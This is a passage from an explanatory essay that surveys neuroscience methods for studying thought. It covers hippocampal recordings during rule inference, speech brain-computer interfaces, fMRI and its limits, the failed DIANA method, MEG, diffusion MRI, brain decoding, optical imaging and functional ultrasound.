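Reasoning is harder to study because a person can often reach the right answer in several ways. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis et al., 2024) used a task that separates inference from memorisation. Patients saw one of four pictures at a time and learned whether to press a left or right button for each. After every 15 to 32 trials, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A patient who inferred the reversal from one mistake could then answer correctly for the other three pictures, while a patient who had only memorised the answers would have to relearn each one.

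The team analysed 36 sessions with 17 patients and 2,694 neurons, 494 of them in the hippocampus. It pooled neurons across patients and compared sessions in which patients made the inference with sessions in which they did not. In the hippocampus, the team could decode which of the two rules was in force only when patients made the inference. The signal was missing on trials that these patients got wrong.

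The arrangement of the activity mattered as well as its content. Let *x*(A, 1) be the average firing of all the recorded neurons when picture A appears under rule 1, written as a list with one number per neuron. A change of rule shifts the activity for pictures A and B by

*u* = *x*(A, 2) − *x*(A, 1) and *v* = *x*(B, 2) − *x*(B, 1)

The researchers measured how closely such shifts point in the same direction:

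parallelism = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A parallelism value near one means the rule changes the activity in the same way for both pictures, so a decoder trained to recognise the rule from picture A will also work for picture B. A value near zero means the changes are unrelated and the decoder will probably fail. In the hippocampus, parallelism was well above chance when patients made the inference and at chance when they did not. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* discusses why this arrangement should help people and animals apply what they have learned to new situations.

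During a break of about four minutes between sessions, the researchers explained the hidden structure to the patients. Five patients who had not made the inference began to do so, and the share of their hippocampal neurons that distinguished the rules rose from 8% to 18%. Four others heard the same explanation but still did not make the inference, and their neurons showed no significant change. The groups are tiny, but this comparison makes it unlikely that merely hearing the explanation caused the change.

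### The five checks applied to the hidden rule

The experiment by Courellis and colleagues came closer to identifying a mechanism than most human studies have, so it is fair to apply the test to it.

The researchers found a brain region and a pattern of activity across its neurons, but not the types of those neurons or their connections. When they excluded the neurons that individually distinguished the rules from the analysis, they could still decode the rule from the rest, so nobody could label a small set of cells as the rule's location. Because they pooled data from several patients, nobody has seen the whole pattern in one brain.

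The electrodes recorded individual spikes, but the main analysis counted them over a full second, almost as long as patients typically took to respond (about 1.1 seconds after the picture appeared). Such counts cannot show the steps by which someone notices an error, concludes that the rule has changed and picks the new answer.

The verbal explanation changed both the patients' behaviour and their hippocampal activity, but nobody perturbed the neurons directly, so the explanation could have acted first on some other part of the brain. Animal experiments partly fill this gap. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* concludes that animals need this region to infer a hidden context, and *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* found related hippocampal activity in both species during correct inferences. But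 silencing a region can't show that the parallel arrangement matters. To show that, an experimenter would have to disturb the arrangement while leaving the rest of the information intact, and find that people stop making the inference but still remember the individual answers.

The account did better under new conditions. Decoders trained on some pictures worked on others, and the pattern held across sessions that used different pictures. But all the sessions used the same kind of task, and the account has yet to predict how people would behave in a different one.

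The researchers ruled out several less interesting explanations, including tissue damage from seizures and differences in firing rate or overall accuracy. They did not rule out the more interesting explanation that another area infers the rule and sends the result to the hippocampus. Part of the frontal cortex also carried a signal for the rule before each picture appeared. Research on the fly's compass was at a similar stage before scientists used a laser to move the bump of neural activity.

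The language studies have the same two limitations. None of them altered the neurons to see whether the person would choose a different word, and few tested two theories that predicted different results.

### Restoring speech without explaining it

Speech implants have improved much faster than explanations of speech. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, an earlier device decoded 62 words a minute but got 23.8% of them wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. A later one reached 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (2026) reports more than 99% accuracy when Casey Harrell, the participant with ALS described earlier, attempted to say sentences shown on a screen. In everyday use at home, where he composed his own sentences, he averaged 56 words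 a minute and rated 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct, which is a looser standard.

The decoder can do this because Harrell has already chosen his words and put them in order by the time his motor cortex prepares to move his lips and tongue. It can therefore transcribe what he says without showing how he thought of it. Decoders of this kind typically estimate which speech sounds the activity represents and then use a language model to find the most probable words, so part of their accuracy comes from the statistics of English.

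Researchers can now also decode some inner speech, which seems closer to thought. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from four participants with implants and decoded sentences that they only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The activity resembled a weaker version of attempted speech, though one component distinguished the two. The team also detected some of the numbers that participants silently counted, and tested ways to stop a device from decoding private speech by accident. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, note that inner speech activates many of the areas used for speaking aloud, which explains why an implant in the motor cortex can detect it. However, the device detects only the words a person silently rehearses, not the reasons that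 led to them, and much thinking may never take the form of words.

A decoder can also respond to the wrong process. In *Don't put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) found that hearing speech can falsely activate a speech implant. *Human precentral gyrus neurons link speech sequences from listening to speaking*, by Xu, Chung and colleagues, suggests why. Neurons in the precentral gyrus were active throughout a task in which people heard a sentence, waited and then repeated it, although this area was traditionally thought only to carry out movements.

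Implants could still help explain language. Harrell has communicated nearly two million words, almost 190 times as many as Cai's eight participants combined. If the neurons near his arrays carry information about whole sentences as well as movements, researchers could use such long records to test theories that they can't test with short hospital recordings.

### Whether describing neurons narrows the theories

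Many neuroscientists would say that the test for a mechanism is too demanding at this stage. Researchers must know what neurons represent before they can propose how a circuit computes it, and until recently they could hardly observe this in people. Debara Tucci, who directs the US institute that helped fund Cai's work, makes this case in NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026), calling such detail necessary for a fuller understanding of how the brain generates speech.

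The findings have made some theories less plausible. Sares argues in *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain* that the scattered grammar cells count against the idea that each language function has its own region. The small number of combination neurons that Bausch's team found counts against any theory that gives each memory a dedicated cell. The separation between speaking and listening cells limits theories in which both use the same neurons. Sares also takes the grammar results as evidence that single neurons can represent high-level features without a pattern across many cells. That may be true of grammar, but it does not seem to hold for thought in general, because the representation of the hidden rule persisted after the cells most sensitive to it were removed.

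These studies are real progress, and the history of image-recognition networks suggests that engineers may not need much more than a good description. But any of the neurons recorded could be like the transistors in the microprocessor whose activity followed a pixel's brightness without directly setting it.

In 1984, James Ranck reported neurons in rats that signal the direction of the head. Without those recordings, theorists would have had no reason to propose that the brain's compass circuit is a ring. But the first direct test of that idea, using lasers in flies, came only 33 years after Ranck's report.

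## Brain scanning without surgery

Doctors implant electrodes only where a patient needs them, but researchers can scan almost any healthy volunteer. They can choose the task, scan the same person for many hours and repeat the experiment on other people. None of the scanning methods detects individual neurons, though. Each measures a physical side effect of many thousands of cells acting at once, and researchers have to infer the neural activity from it.

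### From neurons to a scan

An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet to line up hydrogen nuclei, mostly those in the body's water. It then disturbs them with a radio pulse and records the faint signal they give off, which fades faster where the magnetic field is uneven. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, makes the field uneven once it has given up its oxygen. Blood rich in oxygen therefore looks slightly brighter, and functional MRI tracks these changes in brightness from one image to the next.

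Active neurons use up oxygen, which would darken the image, but nearby vessels widen and the extra blood usually more than makes up for it. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured the steps of this process in 40 people doing mental arithmetic. Where the BOLD signal rose, blood flow typically increased by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%. The two are related by

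oxygen use = blood flow × share of oxygen extracted × oxygen content of arterial blood

so the tissue must have extracted about 3% less of the oxygen passing through it. All this brightened the image by only 0.37%.

According to *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Conscious Animals*, the fMRI signal only starts to change two to three seconds after a stimulus, so a short spoken sentence may be over before the response to its first word peaks.

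### How many neurons share a voxel

An MRI image consists of small cubes called voxels, usually two or three millimetres wide in functional scans. The number of cortical neurons in a voxel follows from the size of the cortex. *Individual Differences in Developmental Trajectories of Global and Subcortical Brain Volumes* estimates that cortical grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies, shrinks during adolescence to about 509,000 cubic millimetres. With the usual figure of 16 billion cortical neurons, the density is

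16,000,000,000 / 509,000 ≈ 31,400 neurons per cubic millimetre

A 2 mm voxel has a volume of 8 cubic millimetres and would hold about 250,000 neurons. A 0.8 mm voxel has a volume of 0.512 cubic millimetres and would hold about 16,000.

| Voxel width | Volume (cubic mm) | Cortical neurons | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 8 | 250,000 | Ordinary whole-brain scans |
| 1.2 mm | 1.7 | 54,000 | First whole-brain scans at 11.7 tesla |
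| 0.8 mm | 0.51 | 16,000 | Studies of cortical layers at 7 tesla |
| 0.35 mm | 0.043 | 1,300 | Small slabs of cortex at 10.5 tesla |

The neuron count is the least certain number in this calculation. The lowest and highest averages in *The uniqueness of the human brain* would put 160,000 to 330,000 neurons in a 2 mm voxel. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* assumes half the density calculated here. The volume of grey matter makes less difference. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* measured 276,000 cubic millimetres in one hemisphere after death, and doubling that to cover both hemispheres would lower the estimates by about 8%.

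A voxel's signal reflects the combined effect of all these cells on the blood. As *The Brain from Within* points out, a scan can miss a small group of active neurons among inactive ones. Two thoughts that involve different cells in the same voxels may also look identical.

### Stronger magnets and cortical layers

Most hospital MRI scanners have a magnetic field of 1.5 or 3 tesla. The MRI signal grows more than proportionally with the field, so a stronger magnet lets researchers use smaller voxels. Companies now sell 7-tesla scanners, and a few research centres have built stronger ones. In August, the French research agency CEA announced the first functional images from its 11.7-tesla scanner, Iseult (*A New Milestone for ISEULT*, 2026).

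*Human fMRI at 11.7T* (Obriot, Amor et al., 2026) describes how much work those images took. In early scans of two volunteers, the team could not find even the default mode network, a set of areas that are active when people rest and that weaker scanners detect routinely. One problem was that the scanner's vibrations disturbed its magnetic field. The team reshaped the magnetic pulses, corrected for head movements during the scan, and scanned four young men, imaging the whole brain every 2.1 seconds. They then found the default mode network, along with clear responses to movement, pictures, arithmetic and language. The voxels were still 1.2 mm wide, larger than those in many 7-tesla studies of small brain areas, so the experiment shows that the scanner works but not yet that it reveals anything new about the brain.

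Smaller voxels can separate the layers of the cortex, a six-layered sheet between 1 and 4.5 mm thick. In sensory areas, signals from the senses arrive mainly in the middle layers, while feedback from other parts of the cortex ends in the layers above and below. An ordinary scan mixes the two, but one that separates the layers could help show whether activity in the visual cortex comes from the eyes or from something the person remembers or expects.

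In *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026) scanned four volunteers at 10.5 tesla, with voxels 0.35 mm wide, while they watched flashing checkerboards. The checkerboards should mainly excite the middle layers of the primary visual cortex. A band of insulated fibres marks the fourth layer and appears as a dark line in the scan, so the team could check directly whether activity peaked there. All four volunteers had a peak at the line, and it reappeared when two of them returned for a second session. When the team scanned one of them at 7 tesla with 0.8 mm voxels, it could see neither the line nor the peak.

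This precision limited the scan to a slab of brain 14 mm thick and slowed it to almost five seconds per image, so the checkerboards had to flash for 24 seconds at a time. The results were also sensitive to small errors in locating the layers, and shifting the estimated positions by about a quarter of a millimetre changed them significantly. When the team deliberately misplaced the inner border of the cortex, the activity seemed to come from the deep layers, as feedback would. Outside the primary visual cortex, researchers do not have that dark line to help them catch such a mistake.

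The same kind of scanner can image some deeper structures. *Functional MRI of the Human Hippocampus at 10.5T* reports scans of the whole hippocampus in four people, each scanned for 50 minutes. The voxels were 0.5 mm wide, with a quarter of the volume of the smallest previously used there. Courellis and colleagues found their signal for a hidden rule in the hippocampus of surgical patients, and scans like these might let researchers look for a coarser version of that signal in healthy people.

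Blood vessels blur the layers, and stronger magnets only partly correct this. Veins drain blood from the deep layers towards the surface, so a change that begins deep in the cortex also brightens the layers above it. *Multimodal laminar characterization of visual areas along the cortical hierarchy* found a similar trend in preserved brains, where no blood flows, which suggests that the tissue itself also contributes. Knudsen and colleagues still saw the signal increase towards the surface, and explain that their 0.35 mm voxels suppress the effect of only the largest surface veins. Reducing the effect of the veins that rise through the cortex would take voxels less than about 0.1 mm wide. A 0.1 mm voxel would hold only about 30 neurons, but its signal would come from a volume 43 times smaller than that of a 0.35 mm voxel.

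### Whether the blood signal can be trusted

Most functional MRI studies assume that a rising BOLD signal means more neural activity and a falling one means less. Epp and colleagues tested this by comparing the BOLD signal with oxygen use, a more direct sign of neural activity. Their volunteers did arithmetic, recalled events from their own lives, performed an easier control task and rested. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. In the comparison of arithmetic with the control task, this happened in 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell.

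These voxels met a change in demand mainly by extracting a larger or smaller share of the oxygen in the blood, and blood flow changed less than usual. If oxygen use increases by 23% but blood flow by only about 5%, a standard model of the BOLD signal predicts that the signal will drop by 1.3%. A researcher who saw only the BOLD signal would conclude that the area had become less active.

Other researchers disputed the 40% figure. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* reanalysed the data and found no statistically significant change in oxygen use across the group in 77.2% of voxels. A measurement that is mostly noise will point the wrong way about half the time, so a high rate of disagreement proves little. That argument is weaker for the voxels where the BOLD signal fell, because their 66% disagreement rate is more than half. In the reviews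 that the journal eLife published alongside the reanalysis, one reviewer noted that failing to detect a change is not evidence that none occurred. Another pointed out that the reanalysis calculated oxygen use by a different method, and that Epp's team seemed to have chosen its own method to keep errors small.

A rise in the BOLD signal across a whole region is reasonable evidence of more activity, but a fall is hard to interpret without further measurements. On average, regions with a rising signal used more oxygen in the original study, while regions with a falling signal showed no significant drop. *Task-evoked deactivations* used a radioactive tracer to measure how much glucose the brain consumed. During a demanding task, consumption increased in parts of the prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate where the BOLD signal was flat or falling. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional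 Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* cites evidence that a falling signal can accompany inhibition, but also a large increase in activity, as in a seizure.

Even a genuine rise does not show which neurons were active. Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026) describes a mouse study that used silicon probes to record thousands of neurons and ultrasound to measure blood volume. Some neurons became more active when a mouse was aroused, and others became less active. Both kinds were present throughout the brain. The total firing rate predicted blood volume poorly, but a model that treated the two groups separately predicted it well in every region and state the team examined. In simplified form, the relationship is

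blood volume = *a* × *P* + *b* × *N*

where *P* and *N* are the activity of the two groups, and *a* and *b* describe how strongly each one affects the blood. Anyone who knows *P* and *N* can calculate the blood volume. But many different pairs of *P* and *N* produce the same blood volume, so a scan cannot tell them apart. Matteo Carandini, one of the study's leaders, compared this to hearing a roar from a distant stadium without knowing which team's fans are cheering.

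### The failure of "DIANA"

Researchers have long wanted an MRI signal that comes directly from neurons. In 2022, a team led by Jang-Yeon Park reported in *Science* that it had found one in anaesthetised mice, with a peak 25 milliseconds after an electric shock to the whisker pad. The team called the method DIANA, for "direct imaging of neuronal activity". It would have combined the location accuracy of MRI with a speed close to that of electrical recordings.

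Two independent teams failed to reproduce the finding, as The Transmitter's *Two studies fail to replicate ‘holy grail’ DIANA fMRI method* (2024) reported. Choi, Im and colleagues (2024) followed the original protocol with a much stronger 15.2-tesla magnet and detected the usual BOLD response to whisker stimulation, but no direct neural signal.

The original signal was a change of only about 0.2%, so minor faults could imitate it. The Transmitter's *Authors retract Science paper on controversial fMRI method* describes two such faults. One of the replication teams saw a peak, but traced it to an electrical pulse that synchronised the scanner with the stimulation and delayed data collection by ten microseconds. The other team saw a peak only when it excluded data that did not look like the signal it was searching for. Park and colleagues retracted the paper in 2025. They confirmed the timing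 fault but still think neurons may contribute to the signal. Their newer data show changes across the whole brain at various times, which a small touch to the whiskers should not cause.

### Fast signals from outside the head

Researchers who need to time brain activity to the millisecond in healthy people use EEG or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical currents. The skull blurs the voltages that EEG records but hardly affects magnetic fields, so MEG usually locates activity better. But MEG barely detects currents that point straight towards the scalp, and its signal weakens quickly for deeper sources.

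Neither method directly shows where a signal began. Suppose that a sensor picks up source *A* twice as strongly as source *B*, so that its reading is 2*A* + *B*. A reading of 6 could mean that *A* is 3 and *B* is 0, that *A* is 0 and *B* is 6, or that *A* is 1 and *B* is 4. A second sensor in another place would settle the matter if there were only two sources. A real brain has far more possible sources than a helmet has sensors. The general form is

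*y* = *Lx* + noise

where *y* is the list of sensor readings, *x* is the list of source strengths, and *L* describes how strongly each source affects each sensor. With 300 sensors and 10,000 patches of cortex, there are at least 9,700 independent ways to alter *x* without altering *y*. Adding sensors helps less and less, because neighbouring ones measure nearly the same thing. Some patterns of current produce no field outside the head at all.

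Software chooses among the possible answers by adding an assumption, for example that only a few places are active or that the total current is as small as possible. An MRI scan of the same person helps by showing where the cortex lies and which way it folds. But the answer is only as accurate as the assumption, so MEG studies are usually more reliable about when something happened than about exactly where.

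Conventional MEG sensors have to be kept close to absolute zero with liquid helium. The insulation holds them a few centimetres from the scalp, in a rigid helmet that fits some heads badly. A newer sensor, the optically pumped magnetometer, shines a laser through a small cell of vapour that lets through more or less light as the magnetic field changes. It doesn't need this cooling, so researchers can mount it against the head in a light helmet. The sensors then receive a stronger signal and move with the wearer, which makes it easier to study children or people doing natural tasks. *New avenues for functional neuroimaging* (Qin and Gao, 2021) credits these sensors with extending MEG from the cortex to the whole brain. But signals from deep sources are still faint, and it is still ambiguous where a signal comes from. The wearer also has to stay in a magnetically shielded room, because the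 Earth's field is hundreds of millions of times stronger than the brain's.

### Maps of fibre bundles

Diffusion MRI maps long-distance connections. It relies on the fact that water moves more easily along a bundle of axons than across it. The scanner briefly applies a gradient, a magnetic field that gets steadily stronger from one side of the head to the other, and then a second one that cancels the effect of the first. The cancellation works only for water that has stayed in place, so movement along the gradient weakens the signal. In the simplest case, the signal that remains is

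*S* = *S*₀ *e*^(−*bD*)

Here *S*₀ is the signal without gradients, *D* is how freely the water moves in the direction of the gradient, and *b* depends on the gradient's strength and timing. The scanner repeats the measurement with the gradient in many directions to find how the fibres in each voxel are oriented, and software joins these orientations into paths.

For pulses of the same timing, *b* increases with the square of the gradient's strength. A stronger gradient can therefore reveal finer structure without longer pulses, during which the signal would fade. The strongest such scanner described so far for the living human brain is Connectome 2.0, at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Ultra-high gradient connectomics and microstructure MRI scanner for imaging of human brain* (Ramos-Llordén, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives its maximum gradient as 500 millitesla per metre, compared with 300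 for its predecessor and 40 to 60 for most clinical scanners. The paper reports that the scanner is at least 30% more sensitive than its predecessor and can estimate the size of cells and axons down to nearly a thousandth of a millimetre. Further increases will be difficult because rapidly changing gradients stimulate the nerves of the person in the scanner. The engineers had to reshape the magnetic coil to protect the face, where nerves were most easily stimulated.

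Those sizes are estimates from a mathematical model, averaged over all the axons in a voxel. Individual axons are still too small to see, as Esty (2026) notes in *The Connectome 2.0 Scanner Captures the Brain in Unprecedented Detail*. The software can also follow the wrong path where bundles cross or touch. Diffusion MRI doesn't show which way signals travel along a bundle or where an axon forms synapses. Researchers can map synapses only in dead tissue.

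The new scanner shows small pathways in the brainstem much more clearly than the old one. That could help test Byrnes's account, in which the brainstem and hypothalamus supply innate rewards to the rest of the brain. A map of nerve pathways could show which areas these structures connect to in living people, but not which types of cell send the signals or what effect the signals have where they arrive.

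### Decoding and predicting scans

Scans contain more information about thought than their resolution suggests. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin scanned three people for 16 hours each as they listened to stories. They first trained a model to predict how a listener's brain would respond to a given sequence of words. To decode a new scan, they used a language model to generate word sequences and kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan. The software compared whole phrases because blood flow changes too slowly to isolate the response to each word.

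The decoder recovered the gist of a story but seldom its wording. When a speaker said she did not have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about someone who had not started learning to drive. At 72% to 82% of moments, depending on the participant, the output was closer in meaning to the story than chance would predict. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. Participants could also defeat a decoder trained on their own scans by silently naming animals.

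Image decoding needs less data from each person. MindEye2, a system Paul Scotti and colleagues described in 2024, used 7-tesla scans of people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. With up to 40 hours of scanning per person, it could pick the photograph someone had seen from a set of 300 almost 99% of the time. When it was trained first on other people and then on one hour of data from a new person, it still succeeded about 79% of the time. But the test photographs resembled the training ones, and researchers in Kyoto found that decoders of this type do much worse on kinds of images absent from their training data. This suggests that the decoders partly choose among categories from their training data instead of reconstructing what the person saw.

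MEG decoders are faster but less accurate. In 2025, researchers at Meta recorded 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. The decoder got an average of 32% of the characters wrong with MEG (19% for the best participants) and 67% with EEG. Wrong guesses tended to be keys close to the right one, so the decoder was probably using activity that controlled the fingers. Like Harrell's speech implant, it decoded sentences that were already composed.

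Other models work in the opposite direction and predict the scan from what a person sees and hears. Another Meta team won a 2025 competition for such models with TRIBE, which combined the internal representations of AI models for text, sound and video. The data came from four people who each spent roughly 80 hours in a scanner, mostly watching television and films. On films unlike those in the training data, TRIBE's predictions correlated with the real scans at about 0.21 on average. The predictions therefore accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the signal, though much of the rest is noise that no model could predict.

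As with the language models that predicted the firing of single neurons, a model that predicts brain activity well may only share information with the brain. Researchers can learn more by giving otherwise identical models different inputs and comparing how well each predicts activity in a given brain area at a given time. For example, one model might receive only the sounds of words and another their meanings.

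### Which of the five checks scanning can meet

Scanning is strongest in comparisons like that, because they address the last two checks in the test for a mechanism. A researcher can build an account from one set of tasks, test it on another set in new people, and choose tasks for which rival accounts predict different results. For example, one theory of moral judgement holds that people first feel that an act is wrong and then look for reasons, while another holds that they consider the reasons first. If earlier experiments had established what the feeling and the reasoning each look like in an MEG recording, a new experiment could show which came first. Functional MRI could show whether the two processes use the same brain areas. A scan that separates cortical layers could help show whether a belief changes activity in a sensory area through feedback. These questions all concern the order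 and organisation of processing, which is Marr's algorithmic level.

How well scanning does on the first two checks depends on what the working parts are. If they are whole areas of cortex, functional MRI can help identify them and MEG may be fast enough to follow them. If they are particular cells, neither method can identify or follow them. A fruit fly's whole brain would fit inside a 2 mm voxel. A scan at that resolution would look much the same whichever way the fly was facing, because the bump of activity would move around the ring without leaving the voxel. Any human circuit that works by shifting activity between neighbouring cells would be just as hard to see.

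A scanner also cannot perturb the brain, so it cannot meet the third check on its own. Researchers can combine it with magnetic stimulation through the skull, or scan people who have brain damage, but both the stimulation and the damage affect very large numbers of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues gave functional MRI and EEG little space in their survey because emulation requires much finer detail. But every finer method for studying how healthy people make moral choices requires surgery.

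## Imaging with light and ultrasound

A microscope can film up to a million neurons at once in a living mouse, far more than electrodes can record, but nobody can yet do this in a living person's brain. Ultrasound shows changes in blood volume in finer detail than most MRI scans, though it can't distinguish individual neurons. Researchers have begun using it in people who are missing part of their skull.

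### Filming neurons

Calcium imaging uses a protein that glows more brightly when calcium binds to it. Researchers breed animals whose neurons make the protein, or deliver its gene with a virus. They then shine light, usually blue, on the brain and film the green light the protein gives off. They can restrict the gene to one type of neuron, so the film shows what kind of cell is active as well as where it is. Similar sensors detect the release of chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine, according to Machado and colleagues, which makes them useful for studying reward.

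The simplest approach is to light the whole surface of the brain and point a camera at it. One such system, COSMOS, films thousands of spots across the top of a mouse's cortex about 30 times a second. But the light from each spot comes from 1 to 15 neurons, because cells above and below the one in focus also glow. Blood absorbs some of the light too, so a change in blood flow can look like a change in neural activity unless researchers measure and subtract the effect. The fluorescent sensor in the neurons can also disturb the brain. Machado and colleagues note that some strains of mice that make the sensor from early in development have abnormal, seizure-like activity.

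Two-photon microscopes remove most of the blur. Their infrared laser emits photons with about half the energy needed to make the sensor glow, so a sensor molecule glows only if it absorbs two at almost the same instant. This rarely happens outside the laser's focus. The microscope moves the focus through the tissue and builds an image point by point, which takes time. The recording of a million mouse neurons used this technique at two frames a second, so a quick decision could begin and end within a frame or two.

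Larval zebrafish are nearly transparent, so a microscope can light one thin layer of the brain from the side, film the whole layer at once and move on to the next. This technique produced the recordings of about 80% of the fish's neurons. But larvae have a limited range of behaviour, so some laboratories are turning to *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult. NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports that the Janelia Research Campus, a large American laboratory, expects to go from about 10 scientists working on the fish to 100 or more. Gerry Rubin, Janelia's founding director, calls the project "a big, risky bet". The scientists hope to explain social interaction by watching the entire brain at work.

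Voltage imaging is fast enough to show single spikes. Its sensors sit in the neuron's membrane and change brightness within about a millisecond of a change in voltage. The Institut de la Vision describes a recent sensor, JARVIS, which joins a light-sensitive protein from a single-celled alga to a very bright fluorescent protein and works under a two-photon microscope. Collecting enough light is difficult. At 400 frames a second, a camera has 1/200 as much time per frame as it has at two frames a second, and the thin membrane holds fewer sensor molecules than the inside of the cell. Recordings at that speed have therefore covered only a few hundred neurons in mice, although brief recordings in zebrafish larvae have approached tens of thousands.

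### Why microscopes can't see deeper

Brain tissue is cloudy because cell membranes, fibres and fluid all bend light by different amounts. Light that has changed direction no longer reaches the focus. For a two-photon microscope, the signal from a given depth is roughly proportional to

(*P* *e*^(−*z*/*L*))²

where *P* is the laser's power, *z* is the depth, and *L* is the distance over which the undisturbed light falls to 37% of its original strength. In mouse cortex, *L* is around 0.2 mm for the lasers these microscopes typically use. At a depth of 1 mm, less than 1% of the light arrives undisturbed, so the laser needs about 150 times more power than it would at the surface. At 1.5 mm it needs about 1,800 times more. Blood and water absorb part of that power and the tissue heats up. Eventually the laser also excites the sensor near the surface, and that glow drowns out the signal from below.

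Three-photon microscopes use longer-wavelength light, which scatters less. If *L* is 0.3 mm, they need 150 times as much power as at the surface when imaging at a depth of 1.5 mm, instead of 1 mm. But three photons rarely arrive together, so these microscopes need more intense pulses and usually take images more slowly. The rise in power with depth explains why imaging in the mouse is limited to depths of 1 to 1.5 mm.

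That depth covers most of a mouse's cortex, which is about a millimetre thick, but doesn't reach the hypothalamus, one of the likely sources of innate rewards. To film cells there, researchers push a thin glass lens into the brain. The lens destroys the tissue in its path and shows only a small area around its tip. Human cortex is up to 4.5 mm thick and most of it lies inside folds, so the same microscope could image only the upper layers of the exposed parts.

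In flies, fish and mice, optical imaging can satisfy more of the test for a mechanism than any other recording method. It identifies the cells and their types. Voltage sensors are fast enough for any neural process, and calcium sensors are fast enough for slow ones such as the fly's sense of direction. Researchers can also add a second, light-sensitive protein to the imaged neurons and use light to switch those neurons on or off. The fly experiments met the third check this way. Researchers have used calcium imaging in monkeys too, but usually through a small window over the surface of the cortex, and with far fewer genetic tools for targeting specific cell types.

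### The obstacles in people

A volunteer would need a foreign gene in many neurons and an opening in the skull. Mice can sometimes be imaged without the opening, because a layer of clear glue makes their thin skulls transparent enough for a blurred view of the brain's surface. Human skulls are much too thick for that. Delivering the gene is just as difficult. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* notes that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that a sufficient dose for an adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

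Calcium sensors work in human cells. Scientists have put them into chosen types of neuron in pieces of human cortex kept alive outside the body, and into human neurons grown from stem cells and transplanted into mice. But nobody has reported imaging these sensors in a living person's brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 judgement that optical recording of single neurons is unworkable in people still holds. Even if gene therapy could deliver the sensors safely, the depth limit would remain.

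Infrared light can measure blood flow through the skull without genetic modification or surgery. In functional near-infrared spectroscopy, a cap shines light of two wavelengths into the head and detects the light that comes out a few centimetres away. Haemoglobin with oxygen and haemoglobin without it absorb the two wavelengths differently, so a computer can work out the change in each. The cap is light enough to wear during a conversation or a walk, but its images are very coarse. *Functional ultrasound imaging of human brain activity* (Rabut, Norman and colleagues, 2024) gives a resolution of around 2 cm and a depth of 1 to 2 cm for the method. A related method, diffuse optical tomography, combines many overlapping light paths into a three-dimensional image, but still cannot show anything smaller than about a centimetre. A cubic centimetre of cortex would contain about 31 million neurons.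 Infrared caps are good for studying babies and natural behaviour, but they add little to what functional MRI reveals about mechanisms.

### How functional ultrasound works

Ultrasound scatters much less than light, so it can show fine detail several centimetres down. A probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the brain and records the echoes. A conventional scanner sweeps a narrow beam across the tissue. Functional ultrasound instead sends out flat waves that cover the whole image plane, so each pulse produces a complete image (Mineault, 2026, *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch*). Sound travels through tissue at about 1,500 metres a second, so an echo from 5 cm down returns within 67 millionths of a second, which would allow up to 15,000 pulses a second.

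A single pulse gives a poor image, so the software combines several sent at different angles. Rabut and colleagues used ten pulses for each frame and took 300 frames in three-quarters of a second. The software then removed the echoes that changed slowly and together, which came from solid tissue. What remained came mostly from moving red blood cells. The brightness of each point in the final image was

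(|*s*₁|² + |*s*₂|² + … + |*s*₃₀₀|²) / 300

where *s*₁ is the remaining echo from that point in the first frame, *s*₂ the echo in the second, and so on. More red cells produce stronger echoes, so the brightness rises and falls with the volume of blood. A sequence of such images shows where blood volume changes during a task.

The wavelength of the sound, its speed divided by its frequency, sets the smallest visible detail. The neuron counts below use the same neuron density for human cortex as the earlier MRI voxel calculation.

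| Frequency | Wavelength | Cortical neurons in a cube of that width | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 MHz | 0.08 mm | About 20 | Shallow imaging, mostly in animals |
| 7.5 MHz | 0.2 mm | 250 | People with a window in the skull |
| 3 MHz | 0.5 mm | 3,900 | Deeper structures |
| 0.5 MHz | 3 mm | 850,000 | Stimulation through the skull |

These are best cases because the image plane is usually thicker than the wavelength and a small blood vessel supplies many neurons.

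Zhang (2026) reports in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* that functional ultrasound takes an image every 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, but that the slow response of the blood limits its effective timing to one or two seconds. It is therefore not much faster than functional MRI, though it is sharper. Like functional MRI, it can't show which neurons caused a change in the blood. Mineault gives the change in signal as up to 20%, compared with a few percent for functional MRI. In the person whom Rabut and colleagues studied, the signal in the most active areas changed by about 4%, which was still enough to detect a response without averaging many repetitions.

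### Imaging through a window in the skull

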